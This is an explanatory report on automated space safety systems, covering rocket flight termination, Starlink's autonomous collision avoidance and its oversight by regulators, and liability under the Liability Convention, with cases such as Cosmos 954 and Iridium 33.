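On the seventh test flight, in January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage before the stage had broken any destruct rule. The stage broke up about three minutes later, and SpaceX concluded that the safety system had triggered by itself. A ground officer could not have destroyed the stage if the command had to travel over a failed link. Automated termination can limit where a failed rocket comes down, but debris still fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait.

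### Paying for a failed launch

The parties largely settle who pays before lift-off. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the licensee must carry insurance, or show equivalent funds, for the "maximum probable loss" from claims by third parties and by the US government. The FAA calculates that sum for each licence. It asks for details including impact locations and the flight safety system itself, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Rocket Launch Financial Safety Net Requirements*. The statute caps the required cover at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government claims, or less if the market does not offer that much at reasonable cost.

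The same section requires the launch company, its customers and their contractors to waive claims against each other and bear their own losses. If the software destroyed a healthy rocket by mistake, the owner of the satellite aboard would normally claim on its own insurance instead of suing the launch company.

The government may pay successful third-party claims above the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. US consumer prices have risen about 2.7-fold since then, so the ceiling is now roughly $4 billion. If the FAA had required $200 million of insurance and a rocket did $900 million of damage to a port, the insurer would pay the first $200 million and the government could pay the other $700 million.

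That second payment is less certain than people sometimes assume. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* makes it depend on an appropriation, or on further legislation to fund a compensation plan. Congress has also given the scheme an expiry date, which it has repeatedly extended. The extension of 2015 covered licence applications completed by 30 September 2025. The section was still in the code in 2026, but expired provisions can remain there, so a company applying now would need to confirm that a later act covers it. (Claims from other countries, such as those for debris on the Turks and Caicos, also involve an international treaty.)

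Even so, the owner of the wrecked port is in a much better position than the hospital that lost its satellite link. Her claim still has to succeed, but she knows which company to sue, and the law required it to arrange the money in advance.

### Why few people objected, and what changes in combat

The software applies a rule that people had already accepted when an officer applied it. A mistaken destruct command usually destroys only a rocket and its cargo, whose owners signed waivers, while failing to send a necessary one might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Because the second error is so much worse, it is reasonable to prefer the faster, automated system, provided the rules are sound.

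The case also depends on the operator knowing before launch where the rocket should be at every moment, so that "off course" can be defined numerically. The radar-hunting munition has a similar rule in its box and two-hour limit, and an army could copy this part of the launch industry's practice with some confidence. But the munition also has to work out whether a truck belongs to an air-defence unit or guides medical flights, and it has no equivalent of a planned trajectory to check that against.

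A commercial launch also has one licensee, which derived the rules, chose the hardware, must report a mishap within 24 hours, and can lose permission to fly. A strike may involve a software vendor, an intelligence agency, a targeting cell and a commander, each responsible for a different part. A military could make one of them responsible for the whole system, much as Part 450 does with the licensee. Secrecy would still make it hard for outsiders to check, and the families of those killed have no insurance policy to claim against.

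Rockets also don't normally face deliberate interference. The FAA's data-loss countdown is meant for ordinary dropouts and malfunctions, but an enemy can jam a munition's satellite navigation. If the munition destroys itself after ten seconds without a position, the enemy can trigger that by jamming it for eleven seconds. If the army removes the rule to keep the munition useful, the munition may fly on with no way to determine whether it has left its box, which puts people outside the box at risk.

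## Satellites that steer themselves out of collisions

The software that keeps satellites apart runs for years and acts constantly, whereas flight-termination software monitors a rocket for a few minutes and usually has nothing to do. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, made 207,152 manoeuvres to reduce collision risk. SpaceX (2026) gave this figure in its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses the network. The total averages one manoeuvre every 76 seconds, so nobody at the company could have thought about each one.

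### From a tracking signal to a thruster burn

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. For most satellites, the warning starts with two US Space Force squadrons, which keep a catalogue of tracked objects and screen each against the others, as the toolmaker KeepTrack explains. Tracking gives every object a predicted path and a covariance, which measures how wrong that path might be. When two paths come close, the satellite operators receive a conjunction data message with the details.

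The operator then estimates the probability of a collision. In a simplified version, with equal uncertainty in every direction, the formula is

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the typical error in their relative position.

Suppose R is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance stays at 500 metres while tracking improves. When σ is 5 km, the probability of collision is about 1 in 500,000, because the objects' positions are so uncertain. It rises to about 1 in 8,000 when σ shrinks to 500 metres, then falls to about 1 in 54 million when σ reaches 100 metres, because a miss is then nearly certain. A low early probability may therefore reflect only poor tracking data.

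For this reason, operators rarely move a satellite on the first warning. They follow the updates and act if the collision probability stays high as the uncertainty shrinks. By convention, they generally move the satellite when it exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023).

The manoeuvre to avoid a collision is small. At an altitude of 550 km, speeding up by 10 centimetres per second lifts a satellite by about 365 metres after half an orbit, or 48 minutes. If the warning comes less than 48 minutes before the possible collision, the same change in speed won't lift the satellite that far in time.

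### What Starlink automates

*Collision avoidance*, from the German aerospace centre (DLR), explains that many organisations leave the final choice to an analyst on call, because a mistake could destroy a satellite and needless manoeuvres use up fuel. SpaceX has automated that step as well. In a passage quoted by the fan blog Tesmanian, the company told the FCC that its satellites can evaluate risk and plan manoeuvres without human input, while people keep an oversight role.

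In the language used for weapons, people are "on the loop" because a Starlink satellite moves by default unless someone arranges otherwise, which occasionally happens. SpaceX staffs a phone line around the clock for other operators. When a Starlink satellite and one from the rival network OneWeb approached each other in 2021, according to OneWeb, SpaceX switched off its satellite's automatic avoidance so that only the OneWeb satellite would move.

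People made the more important choices beforehand. SpaceX set the collision-risk threshold for manoeuvring, which is now 3 in 10 million, with extra criteria based on miss distance. Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns & Shares Key Safety Features* gives the earlier threshold as 1 in 100,000 and quotes a rule that a planned manoeuvre should not push the risk of another conjunction above the threshold. SpaceX also chose where to fly. During 2026 it has been lowering about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 km, as SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China* reports, partly so that dead ones fall out of orbit sooner.

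A threshold 300 times stricter than the convention makes sense for a fleet of this size. Suppose the fleet had 200,000 conjunctions in six months, each just below the threshold, so that no satellite moved. The expected number of collisions would be 20 with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and 0.06 with a threshold of 3 in 10 million. Both figures are upper limits, because most real conjunctions fall well below either threshold. An operator with five satellites has far fewer encounters, so it can accept a higher risk in each one than an operator with 11,000.

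Strictness also has drawbacks. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, an article on Space.com, reports more than 355,000 manoeuvres in a year, 148,696 of them in the first six months. The total is over three times the number in 2024. Each manoeuvre makes a satellite's published path slightly out of date. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) questions whether networks that steer themselves can keep expanding. A satellite in a crowded shell may have to dodge into space that a neighbour was about to use, and SpaceX's rule about other conjunctions prevents this only if the software has the neighbour's planned path.

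### Two operators with different thresholds

Suppose operator A moves its satellites when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, while operator B moves its satellites at 1 in 1,000,000. One of A's satellites and one of B's are due to pass close to each other, with an estimated collision probability of 1 in 100,000. Only B's satellite moves, using fuel to make both satellites safer, and A may never learn why the risk fell. Nobody agreed that B should give way to A, but B will do so whenever the risk falls between their two thresholds.

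SpaceX is in B's position in relation to most other operators. Excluding special arrangements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months. The object Starlink avoided most often was a Chinese satellite called Tiantie, with 1,809 manoeuvres, or about ten a day.

Now suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000, which is above both thresholds. A's satellite is due to pass 50 metres below B's. Both engineering teams have set their software to dodge upwards, because drag from the thin air pulls satellites down anyway and a climb saves fuel later. A's satellite climbs 400 metres, which should put it 350 metres above B's. B's satellite also climbs 400 metres, because its software used A's old path, so they pass 50 metres apart, as they would have if neither had moved.

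Each program followed its rule, and better engineering at one company alone would not have helped. The two operators needed an agreement about which satellite moves, or at least a way for one program to receive the other's new path before acting.

SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time when another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits. The other satellite moves if there is plenty of warning, and the Starlink satellite moves close to the encounter if the risk is still too high. SpaceX calls this "time-domain deconfliction". It keeps both satellites from manoeuvring at once and leaves a second chance if the first manoeuvre fails.

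### Aeolus, 2019

The European Space Agency (ESA) had to move its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus on 2 September 2019 to avoid a Starlink satellite. Several days earlier, SpaceX had decided not to move its satellite, when the estimated probability of a collision was 1 in 50,000. The estimate later rose to 1 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the messages about it, according to The Space Review. The company said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

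The satellite's automatic avoidance system was not switched on, because SpaceX was bringing the satellite down from orbit as a test, though press coverage at the time often treated this as a story about automation. The decision rested with people exchanging emails, one of which did not get through. SpaceNews reports that the event also fell on a three-day holiday weekend. Under today's rule, the satellite would have moved at the first estimate of 1 in 50,000, which is about 67 times the current threshold.

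David Goldstein of SpaceX later agreed with ESA that individual emails were not a workable method. By then, Starlink's operational satellites had made 21 avoidance manoeuvres.

### The Chinese space station, 2021

In December 2021, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, China complained to the United Nations that its crewed space station had twice had to dodge a Starlink satellite, on 1 July and 21 October. China said the satellite in the second encounter was manoeuvring continuously, following an unknown strategy, which made its path hard to predict.

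The United States replied in January 2022 that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision on either date, so it had sent no emergency warning. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or any American agency beforehand.

Both governments could have been telling the truth. SpaceX knew what its satellite was going to do, but China apparently did not, and a satellite that keeps changing course has a large σ for anyone who does not know its planned maneuvers. A crew's commander may also reasonably want more margin than a probability threshold provides. By contrast, Carnegie Endowment describes a conjunction in which two analysts saw the same danger but disagreed about its size.

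SpaceX has since written a rule for this situation. *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* describes a zone around each of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong that Starlink satellites must stay out of. It gives both stations the right of way, so that neither crew should have to move. The commitment is voluntary, though, and China has no obvious means of enforcing it.

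### 134 metres apart, 2026

SpaceX has recently made complaints of its own. In August 2026, its satellite STARLINK-2140 received an updated warning only 30 minutes before an encounter, after another operator's satellite had manoeuvred unannounced. It was too late to fire its thrusters, so it turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible cross-section. The two satellites passed 134 metres apart, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, which relays a note SpaceX published on 6 October.

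The same note describes a better outcome on 1 October 2025. Another satellite manoeuvred four and a half hours before an encounter with a Starlink satellite, which cut the predicted miss distance from about 9 km to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to widen the expected gap to 1 km. SpaceX argues in *Stargaze* that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. This is plausible but not certain, since an alert analyst can approve a manoeuvre in a few minutes. Screening is the slow part in older systems, normally taking several hours, and faster screening would help a human analyst too.

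WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports SpaceX's figure of about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Not all were dangerous, but SpaceX says that in each case Starlink would have lacked the information to respond if the manoeuvre had created a risk. Starlink encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and only about half of those operators shared their flight paths.

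New launches create a similar blind spot. On 12 December 2025, a satellite recently launched on a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. According to Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*, Michael Nicolls of SpaceX complained that nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. The launch company, CAS Space, answered that it had chosen its launch window to avoid known objects and that the encounter came nearly 48 hours after the rocket released its payloads. Chinese researchers reportedly said that trajectory data became available less than 14 minutes before the pass.

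CAS Space had a point, because launch screening covers only the first hours or so of flight. SpaceX notes in its own report that the Space Force can then take from a day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and begin screening them. In that interval, the launch company has finished its job and the satellite's owner may not have begun to publish a path, so there can easily be nobody checking for collisions.

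### Authorisation, supervision and consultation

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. This is why China took its complaint about SpaceX to the United Nations and pointed to the responsibility of the United States. (Who would pay if a manoeuvre failed is a separate question, mostly for the Liability Convention of 1972.)

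The treaty does not define supervision. In Starlink's case, the FCC licensed the network and receives a report every six months on conjunctions, manoeuvres, dead satellites and every case in which a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. SpaceX counted 22 such failures in the latest period, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. It attributed 12 to inconsistent radar tracking, five to the gap after a launch, two to other operators' missing or inaccurate data, and three to an outage of the website that distributes warnings.

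Approving a rule and reading a report can, in principle, count as continuing supervision. An official who had to approve a manoeuvre every 76 seconds would either approve them all without checking or delay them until some satellites collided. Aviation regulators do not approve each turn that an autopilot makes, and few people think they have stopped supervising airlines. Supervision depends on whether the regulator knows the rule, would find out if it worked badly, and could make the company change it.

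On that test, the FCC's supervision looks real but limited. The FCC knows the threshold, but the threshold appears in the report as SpaceX's own practice, and SpaceX describes its reporting as voluntary commitments. The numbers all come from SpaceX. They show how often satellites moved and when a targeted risk remained, but an outsider could not use them to check whether the software estimated the probabilities correctly. News of a failure in the first week of December also reached the FCC only in July, seven months later, which makes it hard to call the supervision "continuing".

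Less data is available about other networks. SpaceX complains repeatedly in its report that few competitors have to publish comparable data. The complaint seems fair, though SpaceX has a commercial interest in making it. A conjunction involves two operators, and the FCC gets this kind of detail about only one of them.

In *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, Loring (2026) asks who authorised the software to decide and within what limits. He argues that people must set those limits before launch because they can hardly update or override a satellite afterwards. His question is a good one, but his argument fits Starlink poorly. SpaceX has tightened its threshold more than thirtyfold from 1 in 100,000, and it sends software updates to satellites in orbit. A regulator could therefore order a change to the rule and expect it to take effect across the fleet.

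To do that well, it would need decision records for a sample of manoeuvres and for some conjunctions where the satellite did not manoeuvre. *Autonomy On Orbit*, by Phillip Cunio of George Mason University, makes a similar case to Durrett's. It argues that investigators need as much traceability as they can get, and that operators could publish records of incidents that autonomous decisions caused.

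If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause potentially harmful interference with other countries' activities, Article IX of the treaty requires it to consult those countries before going ahead. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, argues that this duty depends on decisions being made at human speed and that automated manoeuvres leave no time for consultation. He also thinks such manoeuvres may themselves be harmful interference.

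The second point seems too broad. An ordinary avoidance manoeuvre reduces the danger to both sides, and it would be odd to require diplomats to discuss it first. Consultation makes more sense for an unannounced manoeuvre that puts a satellite within metres of someone else's path. Ormsbee says the duty to consult binds private operators as well as states, but the wording of the treaty article places it on states, even when a company plans the activity.

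He proposes instantaneous consultation between machines. This would prevent the double dodge, although it would be closer to traffic control than to what the treaty's drafters meant by consultation. States could also consult at ordinary speed about the rules themselves. For example, the United States and China could agree on how much notice a satellite must give before moving near a crewed station, and leave the software to apply that rule.

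### Who should move

The simplest remedy is an agreement between two operators. In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would hold course unless SpaceX told NASA otherwise. This removes the risk of both moving. But just over a year later, NASA appeared to consider such ad hoc arrangements insufficient, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022). SpaceX's July 2026 report describes regular meetings and exchanges of flight data with NASA, but it does not mention the agreement or confirm that it is still in force.

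The number of bilateral agreements also grows quickly, and 50 operators would need 1,225 to cover every pair. Hotlines have the same weakness, though they are worth having. De Selding reports in *SpaceX Starlink, China's SSST, Eutelsat OneWeb, Amazon Kuiper, SES O3b* that operators from the United States, Europe and China appeared to commit to round-the-clock lines in 2025. A hotline could have helped with Aeolus but would have done little for STARLINK-2140, which had only 30 minutes.

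A general right-of-way rule would cover every pair of satellites. Such rules at sea determine which of two ships must turn, even if their captains have never met, but no treaty does this for orbit. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, a simulation study in NASA's technical archive, tested several possible rules against a real catalogue of objects. The choice of rule affected the system's efficiency and how the burden was divided among operators. Making the lighter satellite move, for instance, spread the manoeuvres more equally.

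Whoever writes the right-of-way rule decides which operators use fuel, so no rule is neutral. Requiring the newer arrival to give way benefits established fleets. If the more agile satellite has to move, operators have a reason to build less agile ones.

Satcat's *Rules of the Road* describes an existing commercial protocol that assigns responsibility for avoiding a collision mainly by how well each satellite can manoeuvre, and lets operators override the result. The International Organization for Standardization had a committee draft, *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination*, in January 2025. Even a finished standard would be voluntary unless a regulator wrote it into licences.

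NASA has tested whether satellites can coordinate manoeuvres with each other automatically. Its small Starling satellites, which also steer autonomously, shared a region of space with Starlink. NASA extended the Starling mission to test coordinated manoeuvres between the two, because operators otherwise have to arrange them by telephone or email.

National traffic coordination aims to give everybody the same data. The US Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to take over collision warnings for civil and private operators from the military. It began sending warnings to test users in September 2024 and planned a production release for January 2026, according to the office's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. The handover was evidently incomplete some months later, at least for Starlink, since SpaceX's July report still describes warnings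 sent through military channels. TraCSS provides data and warnings free of charge, but they do not require a satellite to move.

SpaceX is building something similar on its own. Its Stargaze system observes passing objects with the star-tracking cameras on its satellites, and the company opened the service to outside operators in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Operators that submit their flight paths receive warnings in return, usually in less than a minute. The service is free and seems much faster than the alternatives. But SpaceX, which has the most satellites, would also hold its competitors' flight plans, and a competitor that disputed a warning would have to raise it with SpaceX.

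In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a law, the EU Space Act, that would require operators to subscribe to a collision-avoidance service. It would apply from 2030 and cover foreign companies that serve European customers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the law and can change any of its terms. Its main advantage over the other remedies is that a company could lose access to a large market by ignoring it. Operators lose very little by ignoring a hotline or a free platform.

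Even a strong European law would not cover every satellite that Starlink has to avoid. In its report, SpaceX singles out Chinese and Russian operators for often sharing neither flight paths nor contact details. In its October note, it adds that some companies keep their manoeuvres secret for commercial reasons, while others want to share them but cannot get their government's permission. Military operators will probably be the last to share their plans, since publishing where a satellite will be in three hours would help an enemy it may need to evade.

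## Who pays for damage by a satellite: Cosmos 954 and the Liability Convention

When a satellite hits something, such as another satellite or a house, the victim's government can ask another government to pay. The rules are in the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention. The law firm Ashurst reports that 100 states have ratified it. Its drafters were thinking mainly of government-owned satellites, and the text never mentions software.

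### Strict on the ground, lenient in orbit

The launching state pays, meaning any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. An object can have several launching states, and the victim's government may demand the full sum from any of them. If a private company owns the satellite, the state still pays and has to use its own law to recover the money from the company.

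Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. If debris from the Starship stage that broke up in January 2025 had gone through a roof on the Turks and Caicos Islands, Britain could probably have claimed compensation from the United States without knowing why the stage failed. The main defence is that the claimant state, or the people it represents, caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose.

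Article III makes a launching state liable for damage to another state's satellite in space only if the damage is due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, gives the usual reason, that both satellite operators took on the risk of space activity and people on the ground did not.

Only states can claim under the Convention. An injured person has to ask a government to take up the case, normally within a year of the damage, and the government may decline. The Convention also excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals, so no claim can be made under it for an American whose house is hit by an American satellite. A foreign victim can sue in the launching state's courts instead, but no state may bring a claim under the Convention for the same damage while that case is pending.

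If diplomats cannot settle a claim within a year, either government can demand a Claims Commission. Each government appoints one member, and the two governments choose the chair together. The commission must publish its decision and its reasons, but the decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith".

### Six million dollars claimed, three million paid

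The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some at lethal levels, according to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

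The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador said the reactor's design should have ensured that it burned up completely, and he offered to send specialists. Canada turned down the offer and asked for immediate answers to its questions about the reactor. The Soviet Union gave only partial answers, in March and May.

The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost C$13.97 million, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada claimed only its extra costs, not what it would have spent on the same people and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and the cost of American help, which they put at about three million dollars.

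Canada argued that the debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this was "damage to property" under the Convention, and that the clean-up was a reasonable way to limit the damage. It did not claim for any injury or wrecked building. It also argued that the Soviet Union was liable under the Outer Space Treaty and general international law, and that the satellite's entry alone had violated Canadian sovereignty.

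Schwartz and Berlin thought the trespass argument extremely weak, but they defended the claim for property damage with an example. In it, an army practising with landmines wanders across a border and cannot say where it laid them. The neighbouring state sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. Nobody could safely use the land until the sweep was over, so Schwartz and Berlin would have the first state pay for the whole sweep. By the same reasoning, Canada could recover the cost of searching places where it found nothing.

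No tribunal considered this reasoning. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol on 2 April 1981 under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration. *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981) gave the sum as $2.55 million, evidently in US dollars. The payment was about half the claim and 21 per cent of the full cost.

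The Soviet Union had conceded that the debris was its own, but the protocol mentions neither the Convention nor liability. *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010) calls the payment *ex gratia*, meaning made without accepting a legal duty to pay, although the protocol does not use that term. Canada gave up the other half of its claim, and apparently also the right it had reserved to claim for damage discovered later. It could have insisted on a Claims Commission, but the Soviet Union could have refused to be bound by the result, leaving Canada with at best a favourable recommendation. Canada may have preferred the three million dollars for that reason.

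Cosmos 954 is a modest precedent. The Soviet Union paid without Canada having to prove why the satellite had failed, which is how absolute liability is supposed to work. But the case did not settle whether clean-up costs count as damage. Geirhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that the case remains the only time a state has invoked the Convention.

### Why nobody claimed for Iridium 33

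On 10 February 2009, the American communications satellite Iridium 33 collided about 785 km above northern Siberia with Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had been out of service since about 1995. Both broke up into debris that will stay in orbit for decades.

It was unclear which state would have been liable for Iridium 33. Iridium, an American company, had bought the launch on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were both launching states. The United States may not have been one, because its government had not procured the launch and the Convention's criteria do not include the owner's nationality. Secure World Foundation (2012) considered the question open, partly because nobody had registered the satellite with the United Nations. Article III covers damage to one launching state's object by the object of "another launching State", and Russia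 had launched both satellites. For that reason, von der Dunk doubts that the Convention applied at all.

Fault was no easier to establish. Russia said that its satellite could not manoeuvre, that international law had not required it to dispose of the satellite, and that Iridium should have moved. Iridium said it had no duty to move even if it had known a collision was coming. Von der Dunk suggests that fault means choosing badly between two courses of action. Only Iridium had a choice, so under this definition the owner of the working satellite would be liable for hitting a defunct one. He finds this result absurd and tries to avoid it by asking what each side knew.

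Neither side seems to have known enough to expect a collision. Public data predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with an error of several kilometres. For an error of 3 km and a combined satellite radius of 10 metres, the simplified formula for collision probability gives about 1 in 180,000, well below the level at which most operators move a satellite. CelesTrak's public warning service predicted a close approach in all 14 of its reports that week but never ranked it in the top ten, according to its *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision*. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* concludes that conflicting information and missing tracking data left both sides unable to prove fault.

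Both governments also had little to gain from a claim, because Russia had lost only a defunct satellite and Iridium said it had a spare ready. They had reason to avoid any finding of fault, too. If a fragment later destroyed a French satellite, for example, liability under Article IV would depend on who was at fault in the original collision, and a government that had already accepted blame would have trouble denying it to France.

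### A satellite that followed its approved rule

Suppose a company in country A operates a satellite with onboard software that steers it away whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Country A's regulator approved that threshold. The software estimates a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting country B's weather satellite, so the company's satellite stays on course, and the two satellites collide.

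The collision alone doesn't prove fault, because about one in 20,000 such encounters should end in a collision even if everybody did their job. The software can't be at fault either, since Article III refers only to the state and to persons. Country B therefore needs to find a person or a government that behaved unreasonably.

Chatzipanagiotis suggests judging this by the Outer Space Treaty's duty to show "due regard" for other states' interests, by technical standards and industry practice, and sometimes by comparison with a careful human. Under that comparison, there would be fault if a reasonable person operating an ordinary satellite would most likely have avoided the collision. He treats this test as a minimum because software can often do better than people. In the example, the test would not help country B, because an analyst using the same common threshold would also have stayed on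 course.

Country B could argue that the threshold was careless. To do so, it would need to know what thresholds similar operators used, how much more fuel a stricter one would have used, and how many encounters the company expected. At this level of risk, the company could expect a collision once in 10,000 years if it had two encounters a year, but once every four years if it had 5,000. A memo showing that someone had calculated the second figure and kept the threshold anyway would be very strong evidence of carelessness. Country B must also show that any reasonable threshold would have required moving the satellite that night. The regulator's approval may protect the company at home, but it hardly helps country A, which is liable for its own fault as well as the company's.

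Inadequate testing is a better argument if the software got the number wrong, for example if the tracking data implied a risk of 1 in 500. To prove it, country B needs the data that the satellite received, the exact software version and the test records, plus the training data if the software learned its method from examples. It must also show that competent testing would have exposed the error. Investigators could run the recorded data through the same version and compare its answer with the standard formula's, even if they could not explain how the software reached that answer. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* therefore seems too pessimistic here when it refers to a "near-total erosion" of fault because nobody may be able to explain an opaque system's choices.

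They would need the records, though, which country A or its company would hold. The Convention lets a Claims Commission set its own procedure but gives it no express power to demand documents. The International Institute of Space Law's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI in Space* (2025) recommends decision logs, clear chains of command and rigorous testing, which would at least ensure the evidence existed.

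The evidence for a failure to coordinate is more ordinary. Country B would want to know whether the company published its satellite's planned path, whether anyone answered warnings, and how much time was left before the collision when they did. The bug that hid messages about Aeolus from SpaceX's operator in 2019 would have been important evidence if the satellites had collided. Industry practice matters too, and The Space Review's *Billiards in space* blames Iridium for taking less care than other operators did. But country B's own operator could also have made contact. The Space Review's article on the anniversary describes liability in orbit as shared according to each side's negligence. The Convention prescribes that division only for harm to a third state, so a commission would have to justify it here by the general appeal to "justice and equity" in Article XII.

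Finally, country B could accuse country A of failing to supervise the company. Chatzipanagiotis explains that states must make serious efforts to prevent foreseeable harm, and take more care where the risk is greater, but do not guarantee that no harm will occur. The evidence would come from the licence file and from how officials responded to the company's reports. Country B would have a good case if officials had read about two similar miscalculations in spring and ordered no correction by autumn, but probably no case if the error had never appeared before.

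### Does losing a connection count as damage?

The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to people's health, or lost or damaged property. Suppose the collision destroys a communications satellite instead, and a hospital in a third country loses its link, but nobody is hurt and all the hospital's equipment still works.

The hospital's best argument is the one Schwartz and Berlin made for Canada. They held that people damage property when they make it less suitable for the purposes its owners value, even if its physical structure is unchanged. A satellite dish with no satellite is less suitable for its purpose. The Convention does not restrict property to physical things, so the hospital might also argue that its service contract is property. Article XII also aims to restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage.

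But Schwartz and Berlin also point out that the drafters wrote "damage means", not "damage includes", so the list is closed, and it does not include lost service. In Canada, dangerous material was, or may have been, lying on the land, whereas the hospital's dish is undamaged and could point at another satellite tomorrow.

The broad reading would also have implausible consequences. The hospital is on the surface of the Earth, where liability does not require fault. If its lost link counted as damage, Article IV would make both launching states fully liable for it, including the one that was not at fault in the collision. Every shop and household that lost service could ask its government to claim on the same basis. States are unlikely to have agreed to such wide liability without mentioning it.

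Indirect loss is easier to recover if it follows from damage that the definition clearly covers. The owner of the destroyed satellite has lost property, and could argue under Article XII that full restoration includes the income it would have earned. If a patient died because a surgeon lost the link, the family's claim would be for "loss of life", and the dispute would be about causation, for instance whether the hospital should have had a second connection. Schwartz and Berlin note that the drafters relied on those same general principles in Article XII to determine when damage is too remote.

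The hospital that lost service in the November earthquake is worse off than any of these claimants. No satellite hit anything, and the one that served the hospital followed the company's software commands. If the hospital is in the launching state, the Convention excludes it anyway. Its claim depends on its contract. American launch law leaves a similar gap. According to Geirhofer and colleagues, the compulsory waivers between launch companies and their customers cover injury and property damage but not other losses.

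### Proposals for reform

The International Institute of Space Law thinks that the launching-state rule still works when satellites use AI, because a victim can always find at least one state to claim from. This argument is convincing for damage on the ground. For damage in orbit, the claimant still has to prove fault, so most proposals would make fault easier to prove or remove the requirement.

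One proposal is to hold launching states liable for any damage that an autonomous satellite causes, without proof of fault. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, expect resistance from states that could end up paying for a badly designed system chosen by another launching state. The proposal also runs into a logical difficulty when two autonomous satellites collide, because each state is liable for the other's loss, and the only obvious way to decide which should bear more of the cost is by fault.

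Graham and colleagues discuss a binding protocol that would define "fault" and state that a space object includes its software. Chatzipanagiotis thinks software already counts as a component, so the definition of fault would be the more useful part. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and states have not agreed on a new UN space treaty since 1979. Graham and colleagues also consider a public register of satellites that use AI, which would list each system's purpose, maker and type of training data. Companies may refuse to disclose this information, particularly if a claimant could use it against them.

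Another option is to make one named company responsible for each system. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends the approach of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. A space licence could do the same. The International Institute of Space Law instead proposes that contracts assign mission risks to the operator and defects in design or updates to the developer. Software suppliers may not accept that, since some of the commercial contracts the Institute quotes disclaim all liability for what the AI produces. A change of threshold sent to a satellite in orbit could also count as either a mission risk or a defect in an update.

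Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available. The United States requires it for launches, but von der Dunk wrote in 2010 that American licences for operating a satellite did not require cover for claims under the Convention. The main objection is that liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable, so if nobody can prove fault, as with Iridium 33, the victim gets nothing from the other operator's policy. Premiums would also weigh most on new companies with one or two satellites.

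A compensation fund could pay without any finding of fault. Shipping has funds of this kind for oil spills from tankers, financed by companies that receive the oil. Satellite operators could pay a levy for each satellite, but careful operators would then subsidise careless ones unless somebody could measure how careful each one was. Much of the debris also comes from old government satellites, whose owners might refuse to contribute. A fund could adopt a wider definition of damage than the Convention's and compensate people who only lost service, but paying $100 each to two million subscribers after one collision would cost $200 million, even if nobody was hurt.

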